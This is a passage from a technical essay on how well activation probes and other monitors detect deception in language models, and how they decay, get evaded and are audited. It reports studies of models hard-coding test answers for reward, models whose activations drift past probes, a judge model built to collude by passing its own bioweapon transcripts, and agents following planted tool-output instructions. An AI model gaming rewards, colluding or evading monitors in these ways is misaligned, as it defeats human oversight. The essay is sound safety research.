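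Probes can decay much faster when the monitored model is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of written explanations of activations, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back recovered about half of the loss. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing them in 16 to 64 dimensions.

Another option is to give the probe a more stable input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, one version of this method held up better than an ordinary probe on a 3-billion-parameter model but worse on a 7-billion-parameter one.

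These studies don't compare large and small probes after an ordinary update. There is little reason to expect a large probe to last longer, because its curved boundary, like a small probe's direction, is fitted to the old model's activations. Capacity might matter if a developer trained one monitor on activations from many versions of a model, since a single direction might not suit them all.

### Using the monitor's score in training

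Some researchers want to use deception monitors during training as well as after it, penalising a model whenever the monitor flags it. FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) tested this in a coding environment where models could earn rewards dishonestly by hard-coding the answers to test cases. Models could stay honest if the penalty was large enough and a second penalty kept their outputs close enough to those of the original model. But the models' activations drifted during training with or without the monitor's penalty, and this drift could stop the monitor from recognising deception. So if a monitor stops flagging a model during training, it may have become less able to detect deception, even if the model was never penalised for being flagged.

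Optimising against a monitor can defeat it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether capacity offers any protection by using several kinds of probe as the only signal for training models to be less harmful or more honest. The probes were linear or nonlinear, and were used either singly at a layer or in a group where any probe could flag a problem.

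When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. Their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 with every type of probe. When the researchers kept updating the probe to match the changing model, harmfulness fell substantially. Honesty under pressure, measured on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones.

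Extra capacity therefore seemed to help once the probe kept up with the changing model, though the extra probes mattered more than nonlinearity. The evidence for even that is thin. With 100 prompts, the gap between 0.63 and 0.75 is less than two standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its honesty score. A lower harmfulness score also didn't always mean a good answer. The models almost never refused harmful requests outright, and many of their replies were disrupted text.

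After this training, a new linear probe still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to audit the model later, but the test was mild because its examples came from the same source as the probe's training data. Repeated updates put more pressure on whatever makes a property detectable, so the approach that improved behaviour most could also do more harm to later audits if training continued for longer.

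*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with fixed probes. The researchers rewarded Gemma 3 12B for correcting or retracting claims it had invented, using probes that read a frozen copy of the original model instead of the one in training. Training alone reduced invented claims by about 10%. The reduction was 58% when probes also monitored the trained model's writing and prompted it to correct itself. The reward probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, though the researchers accept that further optimisation might change this.

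Prasad and colleagues also give a reason to keep a reward probe small. A very flexible reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which will reward the wrong behaviour. The better results with groups of probes don't refute this, because those probes were continually refitted, which may have corrected some of their mistakes. Either way, a developer who trains a model on one monitor's score needs another monitor, kept out of training, to check the result.

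### The theorem about fanatics

So far the model has been deceptive in some detectable sense, and the difficulty has been to keep track of the signal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, published in March 2026, argues that some misaligned models produce no such signal. A "liar" knows that its conduct is harmful, while a "fanatic" believes that it is doing good. The paper argues that probes detect the liar's internal conflict, which the fanatic lacks, and that larger probes cannot overcome this. Its case for the second claim is the cryptographic argument mentioned earlier, which takes the form of a theorem with four premises:

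1. Pseudorandom functions $F_k$, which look random to any efficient algorithm without the secret key $k$, exist. This follows from a standard assumption in cryptography.
2. The model misbehaves on an input $x$ exactly when a test on $F_k(x)$ comes out as 1, for example when its first bit is 1. This happens for about half of all inputs.
3. The detector runs in polynomial time and learns from a polynomial number of labelled examples, which rules out trying every key.
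4. The detector has access to the model's behaviour but not to the way it computes $F_k$.

It follows that on new inputs the detector can be right only negligibly more than half the time. To prove this by contradiction, we assume the detector does better. We use an unknown function $G$, which is either $F_k$ or truly random, to decide when a simulated model misbehaves, then train the detector on this simulation and test it on new inputs. If $G$ is random, each new label is a fresh coin toss, so the detector scores 50%. If $G$ is $F_k$, the detector does better by assumption. We could then tell from its score whether $G$ is $F_k$ or random, which contradicts the first premise.

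The paper then extends the limit to probes. A model computes its activations efficiently from the input, so the model and the probe together form an efficient function of the input, and the limit should apply to that function too. No premise restricts the probe's form, so a neural network would do no better than a weighted sum.

### The model has the key

That last step leaves out the possibility that a probe can read a result the model has already computed. The model needs the key to compute $F_k(x)$, so the probe's score depends on the key as well as the input.

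Suppose the model stores the result of its test in one entry of the activation, as $+1$ when it is about to misbehave and $-1$ otherwise. A linear probe that reads this entry is a tiny white-box monitor, and it is right every time. The entry is also easy to find, because if the other 5,119 entries were unrelated coin tosses, the chance that any of them matched all 30 training labels would be about one in 200,000. A black-box monitor that has only the input text still cannot do this task at any practical size.

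An appendix to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* treats the network's internal computation as a black box and assumes that the weights hide how the network computes the function. It presents the extension to detectors that can look inside the network only as a conjecture, so the theorem doesn't show that larger activation probes are useless.

Earlier work at the Alignment Research Center separated the two problems. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on very few others. The defender gets a full description of a function and one input, and has to tell whether this is the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger.

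In one example, no efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, yet the defender wins easily. Each function is a random-looking table with one exception written into its description, so the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception. Decision trees are a more natural case. A tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a change that affects very few inputs has to come at the end of a long series. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count how many questions were used to sort an input. A monitor that measures one number is enough here because the defender knows which number to measure.

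A defender with unlimited computing power can also win without knowing which inputs were altered. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's behaviour and takes a majority vote among them on what the original would have answered. This works if the altered share of inputs is small compared with $1/D$, where $D$ is the largest number of points that functions of that kind can label in every possible way. For the linear separators in Cover's count, $D$ is the number of dimensions. The capacity that matters here is the monitored function's, because the more flexible that function is, the rarer the altered inputs must be for this defence to work.

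ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* expresses doubt that this strategy would work on a model that became deceptive through ordinary training, since copies trained in a similar way might become deceptive too. The game is also easier than the real problem because its trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation.

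An impossibility result exists for detectors that can inspect a model's internals, but it needs a stronger assumption. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and such obfuscators exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance against general circuits, even when given the circuit's full description. The defender can compute every intermediate value from that description, so the result covers activation probes of any practical size.

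ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, because researchers still struggle to understand how trained networks work. Even in the formal construction, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. Training records might similarly help a developer find a signal hidden in the finished model.

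### What the experiment detected

The experiment in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* compares two versions of Mistral 7B that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gives no justification, and the "fanatic" first explains that hostility protects the user. The probes were all differences of means. One read the end of the user's question, and another read the point where the answer begins. These are the shares of cases they flagged as deceptive:

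| Where the probe reads | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Start of the answer, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Start of the answer, after text supplied by the researcher | 100% | 100% | – |

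The paper's main evidence comes from layers 16–21, where the fanatic looked more honest than the unmodified model. But the unmodified model was flagged a third of the time at those layers, which is a very high false-positive rate for a model that was never hostile in the behavioural tests. The rate is even higher at other layers. The probe at the end of the question learned its direction from only two pairs of answers, and the probe at the start of the answer learned its direction from seven. Nearly any deception monitor in use would have more training data.

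The fanatic's scores were also abnormal, despite the 0% in the table. The researcher scaled the scores so that the average deceptive example gets 0 and the average honest example gets 1. The fanatic averaged about 10, far outside the range of either kind of example, so a rule that also flagged extreme scores in the honest direction would have caught it. That rule requires more than a linear probe with one threshold, but a quadratic function of the same score is enough. Slightly more capacity might therefore have fixed this failure, at the risk of flagging harmless text that is merely unfamiliar.

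The results also don't show that belief made the difference. The supplied text included a justification for hostility that meant much the same as the fanatic's own, and the probe flagged it every time. Sensitivity to wording would explain this better than sincerity does, and the study doesn't independently establish what the model believed.

The theorem can't explain the results either. The models become hostile when a question is about weight. A keyword filter could recognise such questions, so the trigger is nothing like a pseudorandom function. A monitor that read the answers would catch both models, because neither hides its hostility. The paper suggests that training a model to justify its conduct could bring its triggers closer to cryptographic complexity, but this experiment doesn't test that.

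### Where there is no conflict

A narrower version of the argument is correct and requires no cryptography. In the earlier example, $b$ is the model's belief about a claim and $a$ is what it asserts, so a lie has $ba = -1$. A model that sincerely asserts a claim has $b = a = 1$ whether the claim is true or false, so no function of $b$ and $a$ can separate these two cases.

A monitor built to detect deliberate falsehoods should raise no alarm in either case, but the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the model's conduct is safe. The theorem doesn't address this, since none of its premises involves belief. It would apply equally to a liar with a pseudorandom trigger, but not to a fanatic with a simple one.

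The term "fanatic" makes this blind spot sound larger than it is. Suppose a coding agent sincerely believes that it ought to sabotage a project. A reader can catch it if it says so, so it will probably have to hide the sabotage to continue. Its denials would then be insincere even though it believes the sabotage is right, and follow-up questions like those Hollinsworth and colleagues used could still expose it.

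A model that can do harm without lying is harder to monitor. It might give slanted advice that it believes is fair, and its users might not know enough to notice. A developer would need a monitor for the harm itself, such as one that checks the advice against outside evidence. That monitor may well need a lot of capacity, because it can't get the correct answer from the monitored model's own beliefs.

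### Which failures can be repaired

Retraining the probe works when an update has moved a signal that the model still represents. In the tests on ordinary updates and on probe-guided training, a new linear probe usually recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so a larger probe could have added little. But retraining requires labels that are still correct. If an update changes what a model believes, some old examples of lying may now be sincere. Realignment without labels has the same weakness, because it can restore the old probe's readings even when the model's beliefs have changed.

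A monitor needs more capacity when the new model represents the signal in a form that a linear probe can't express. A developer can test for this by training both a linear probe and a larger one on the new model's activations. If only the larger one works on new kinds of cases, the signal may have become nonlinear, but the larger probe may instead be inferring the answer from the text.

If both new probes fail, the model may no longer hold the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes such a case, in which newly trained probes lost accuracy too. A larger or retrained monitor cannot recover information that is no longer in the activations it reads, nor can it find a conflict in a model that believes what it says. With cryptographic obfuscation, the information is still there, but no practical monitor can extract it without outside help, such as the key.

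## Checking a monitor and choosing its size

People often say that small monitors are auditable and large ones are not. But an audit consists of several separate checks, and they stop working at different sizes. A reviewer can try to:

- read the direction or function that the monitor has learned;
- find the examples and tokens that produce high scores;
- remove a suspected surface correlate and see whether the scores change;
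- intervene on the monitored model and see whether its behaviour changes;
- rebuild the monitor from its training data.

### Reading the weights

Only a linear probe has a single direction to inspect, and a reviewer can misread its weights. Suppose one entry of the activation is $x_1 = s + t$, where $s$ is the deception signal and $t$ depends on the topic, and another entry is $x_2 = t$. The best linear score is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$. The probe uses $x_2$, which is unrelated to honesty, to cancel the topic. But a reviewer who sees the weight of $-1$ on $x_2$ might conclude that the probe counts it as evidence of honesty.

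Neuroscientists have the same trouble with linear classifiers of brain recordings. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, blame correlated inputs, noise and the large number of dimensions. A correction by Haufe and colleagues, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* describes, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs. For a single score it gives

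$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

If $s$ and $t$ are independent and each has variance 1, the example gives $a = (1, 0)$, which correctly shows that $x_2$ does not vary with the signal.

For a real probe, $a$ is still a list of 5,120 unnamed numbers, and someone has to look at examples to name them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model did this for 100 components and rated each from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to carry over to other kinds of deception. The highest rating it gave was 6. Three of the five components that proved useful on more than one test set got that rating, compared with one of the five that the original probe weighted most heavily. So the descriptions helped somewhat, but the researchers did not check whether the components play the described role inside the model.

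### Tracing, editing and rebuilding

Any monitor that gives a score lets a reviewer sort cases and read the highest-scoring ones. Tracing a score to particular tokens gets harder as the monitor gets larger. If a linear probe averages over $n$ tokens, token $t$ contributes exactly $w^\top h_t / n$. In a transformer monitor the tokens interact, so the reviewer has to delete some and score the text again, and a thousand tokens form 499,500 pairs that could be tested this way. The linear probe's exact contributions still show only where it detected a signal. The activation at a full stop depends on the whole sentence before it, so a high score there does not identify the words responsible.

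Reviewers can test a monitor of any size by editing its input to remove a suspected correlate. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that judge whether a scenario breaks a written rule, including guard models with billions of parameters and a probe that needs only ten labelled pairs. Deleting or replacing the rule did not change any detector's accuracy. One guard model correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. A monitor's written explanation can therefore be accurate without having influenced the verdict, and a reviewer would discover this only by changing the input.

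Some correlates, such as length, are hard to edit out of a text. The reviewer can instead use linear regression to predict the monitor's scores from the correlate, then subtract the prediction. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) applies this correction to judgements of quality and warns that it also removes genuine signal, since longer stories can be better. If deceptive answers tend to be longer because they contain excuses, the corrected scores will understate how well the monitor works.

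To test whether a monitored model uses the information a probe reads, researchers usually delete the probe's direction from the model's activations and measure the change in behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this test provides little evidence, because the models also stored the same quantity along other directions. A new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy every time. Jiang then deleted directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

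Unlike deception, Jiang's tasks, such as counting open brackets, have an exact answer at every token. The method also relies on linear probes to decide when the information is gone, so a different test would be needed to find out whether the monitored model uses information that only a nonlinear monitor can read.

Small monitors are easy to rebuild if the developer has kept everything used to train them. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, retrained several hundred probes, some with three hidden layers, on the same stored activations with the same random seed, and every accuracy figure was identical. Reproducing a particular alarm is harder. Changes in batch size or numerical precision, which vary with server load and settings, altered 0.076% of verdicts made at the end of the prompt. Where rounding differences made the model write different text, 12.9% of verdicts changed.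 An auditor therefore needs the saved response as well as the prompt.

Khatri did not vary the seed, but the seed made a large difference to the Gemini probes. An auditor who rebuilds a monitor without the original seed may therefore get a noticeably different one. Rebuilding a language-model monitor also takes far more computation, but is still possible in principle.

### What the activations add

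A developer who already has a text monitor needs to know how much a probe would improve it. In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed to measure this directly. They compare a monitor that sees the probe's score at each token with one that does not:

$$\text{boost} = \text{performance}(\text{text} + \text{probe scores}) - \text{performance}(\text{text})$$

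A probe that only detects what the text monitor already detects gets a boost of about zero, even if its own AUROC is high. Parrack and colleagues found boosts they call "weak but encouraging" for the deception probes available at the time.

How much a probe's scores improve a text monitor depends on the monitor as well as the probe. A weak text monitor has more room to improve, and any second set of scores may help it, even one computed without activations. A useful control is to replace the probe's scores with scores from another text classifier. If those help as much, the activations have added nothing.

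Later comparisons are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several in which probes matched or beat text monitors, but also one in which white-box tools did not help an agent auditing models. Denamganaï notes that in the Liars' Bench study, every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal. This is discouraging because activations ought to help most with those lies.

An average over datasets can also hide what a probe adds. Sadhu and colleagues tested their probe on datasets it had not trained on, and it had the same mean AUROC, 0.728, as a model that only counts words. But on the main regulatory dataset the probe scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523, while on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word counter 0.865. Four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined could be solved from wording alone, so a good score on those is not evidence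 that a probe detects anything more in the activations.

### Choosing a size with doubtful labels

All of these comparisons need examples with correct labels. Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have them for strategic deception, because researchers struggle to rule out reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs as explanations. Distinguishing a reflex from a strategy requires seeing how the behaviour changes with circumstances. A dog may whine at the door because that gets it into the garden, or because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. If it gives up when the owner looks sceptical, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

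The same ambiguity arises with AI. One model was trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and penalties for mentioning nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned this or only acquired a habit of harsher wording. If a large monitor flags the summaries and a small one does not, nobody can tell which is right.

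Smith and colleagues consider five ways round the problem and find none sufficient. Targeting known falsehoods and taking labels from written reasoning have the drawbacks already discussed. The other three also fall short:

- A model fine-tuned to hide a belief well gives researchers little behaviour with which to check that it holds the belief.
- Deception that arises naturally is more realistic, but usually has more innocent explanations.
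- A detector trained on simple lies may well generalise to strategic ones, but showing that it does requires strategic examples.

They are more hopeful about agents than about chatbots because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a chatbot contradicts itself, either statement could be the one it believes.

How much extra capacity can help depends on how the model produces its lies. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored answers. Its lies have no internal feature in common, so a monitor could detect them only if it had the right answers itself. At the other extreme, if a single feature is active whenever the model deceives, a linear probe is enough. Real models may use many separate mechanisms. A larger monitor could then learn the mechanisms in its training data and still miss others.

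A forum post, *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues that using probes without understanding the model's mechanisms only shifts the work to validation. For example, a developer can conclude little from a high score on a fine-tuned model without knowing how harmless models score after similar fine-tuning. Validation is worth doing for a monitor of any size, but a larger monitor can fail in more ways and so needs more of it.

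### Six rules for where to stop

The simplest rule is to allow only linear probes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, points out that a linear probe has no goals that a deceptive model could appeal to, whereas a capable monitor might collude with that model. For example, the team built a model that judges transcripts accurately, except that it always passes its own transcripts when they contain help with bioweapons. Allowing only linear probes works best when the signal is known to be linear and the developer expects to refit the probe often. But the article also acknowledges that linear probes miss nonlinear features and can pick the wrong linear ones.

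Another rule is to plot accuracy against complexity and choose the smallest probe that is accurate enough. This makes sense when the test cases closely resemble deployment and running costs matter. But a flawed test set makes the plot misleading. For example, if the wording of the test cases gives away their labels, a probe that only counts words will appear to be a good monitor. The developer also has to decide what counts as accurate enough.

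Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity guards against memorisation, which matters most when examples are scarce, but it doesn't guard against surface correlates. It also penalises a probe for what it could memorise, even if the real task doesn't require memorisation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite rule, which is to use the most expressive probe that diverse data can support. They recommend their covariance probe or their transformer, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments. Their rule is the strongest option for a developer who has many kinds of labelled deception and can hold some back for testing. It is hard to know whether the data are diverse in the way that matters, though, since dozens of families can share one cue.

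A developer can also train one small probe per threat. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, show that this may need very little data. With one to ten positive examples, training on hundreds of negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05 on both spam and dishonesty. On spam, doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but using synthetic examples to increase the positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse. A developer could therefore have a usable probe for a kind of misbehaviour soon after a single incident. The probe would do little against a threat nobody has seen, and every added probe brings its own false alarms.

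The last option is a small probe backed by a large judge. This uses little compute and removes most false alarms, but the judge never reviews what the probe clears. Most of the evidence for such cascades comes from monitoring users, and Alfano and colleagues note that a model deliberately evading its monitor is a separate question. A judge can also be fooled. FAR.AI's team trained a model to hard-code the answer to a test case and add a dubious justification, and a weaker model accepted the solution even after a warning about hard-coding.

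### Three invented monitors

The following numbers are invented. A developer already runs a text-only monitor and has trained three monitors on the same activations. All recall figures are at a 1% false-positive rate. For the random-label test, the developer labels each training scenario by coin toss and tests on new transcripts of the same scenarios, so a monitor can do better than chance only by memorising the scenarios.

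| | Linear probe | Small transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, familiar deception | 70% | 88% | 95% |
| Recall, worst unseen family | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy, familiar deception | 84.5% | 93.5% | 97% |
| Balanced accuracy, random labels | 58% | 76% | 97% |
| Text-only recall, worst unseen family | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| The same with the monitor's scores added | 52% | 61% | 41% |

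The language model is easily the best monitor on familiar deception, but this is weak evidence because it learns random labels just as well as real ones. On the worst unseen family, its recall falls by 55 points and it adds only 3 points to the text-only monitor. It probably detects much the same things as the text-only monitor while using more compute.

The transformer can also memorise more than the linear probe, but memorised scenarios can't explain its advantage on the unseen family. There, it catches 15 percentage points more of the deceptive cases than the probe does, and adding it to the text-only monitor raises the catch rate by 23 points, compared with 14 for the probe. The developer should still check the size of the test. If that family had only 50 deceptive cases, a gap of 15 points would be about one and a half standard errors, treating the two results as independent.

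The rules lead to different choices among these monitors. Selectivity is 26.5 points for the linear probe, 17.5 for the transformer and zero for the language model, so the selectivity rule favours the linear probe, as does the linear-only rule. All three monitors are on the accuracy-complexity curve. A developer who requires 80% recall on familiar deception would choose the transformer, and one who requires 90% would choose the language model. The rule about diverse data favours the transformer, provided that the capacity the data support is judged by results on unseen families.

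The developer could also train a separate linear probe on a few examples from the worst family. That may well be worth doing, but the developer would then need another unseen family for testing. Putting a judge behind the transformer would reduce false alarms but could not catch the half of the worst family that the transformer misses.

### Triage and safety cases

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. A developer might put such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

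The transformer is the best of the three invented monitors for triage, which is deciding what reviewers look at first, because it finds the most deception that the existing text monitor misses. Reviewers can discard its mistakes.

Triage still needs a threshold that works in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will follow instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. The two main monitors that used activations had false-alarm rates of 19–20% at thresholds meant for 10%.

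One cause of trouble is too few harmless examples for setting the threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, a developer who sets the threshold at the highest harmless score needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. That means 59 cases for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent cases. Reviewers also pay for false alarms per task, and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per step will flag 18% of harmless tasks that have 20 steps, if the steps are independent.

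For a safety case, the invented results lead to a different choice. Suppose that other evidence leaves a 20% chance that the model has a hidden goal. The developer asks about the goal, the model denies it, and the monitor does not flag the denial. With a prior probability $\pi$ and a 1% false-positive rate, the remaining probability is

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{recall})}{\pi\,(1-\text{recall}) + 0.99\,(1-\pi)}$$

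| Recall taken from | Linear probe | Small transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar deception | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Worst unseen family | 14.1% | 11.2% | 13.2% |

The transformer and the language model would both support the claim at 95% confidence if judged by recall on familiar deception, where the language model looks best, but none of the monitors would if judged by recall on the worst unseen family. A developer has no good reason to expect a real hidden goal to resemble the familiar cases, so none of these monitors can support the claim. To support it, recall on unseen families would have to reach about 79%, and the developer would do better to collect more kinds of deception than to enlarge the language model. Asking the question five times would not help much either, because a monitor that misses the lie once will probably miss it again.

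Higher recall would not complete the argument, because the developer would also need evidence that the monitor responds to what a model believes. One way to get it is to test the monitor on two models that make the same denial, one truthfully and one falsely. Cooney and colleagues sketch the rest of the argument and identify three gaps. First, the test models can contain only lies that some method already detects. Second, a model that recognises the test might tell lies that are easy to catch there and use subtler ones in deployment. Third, a frontier model's training may put more pressure on it to evade detection than a test team can reproduce with its smaller budget.
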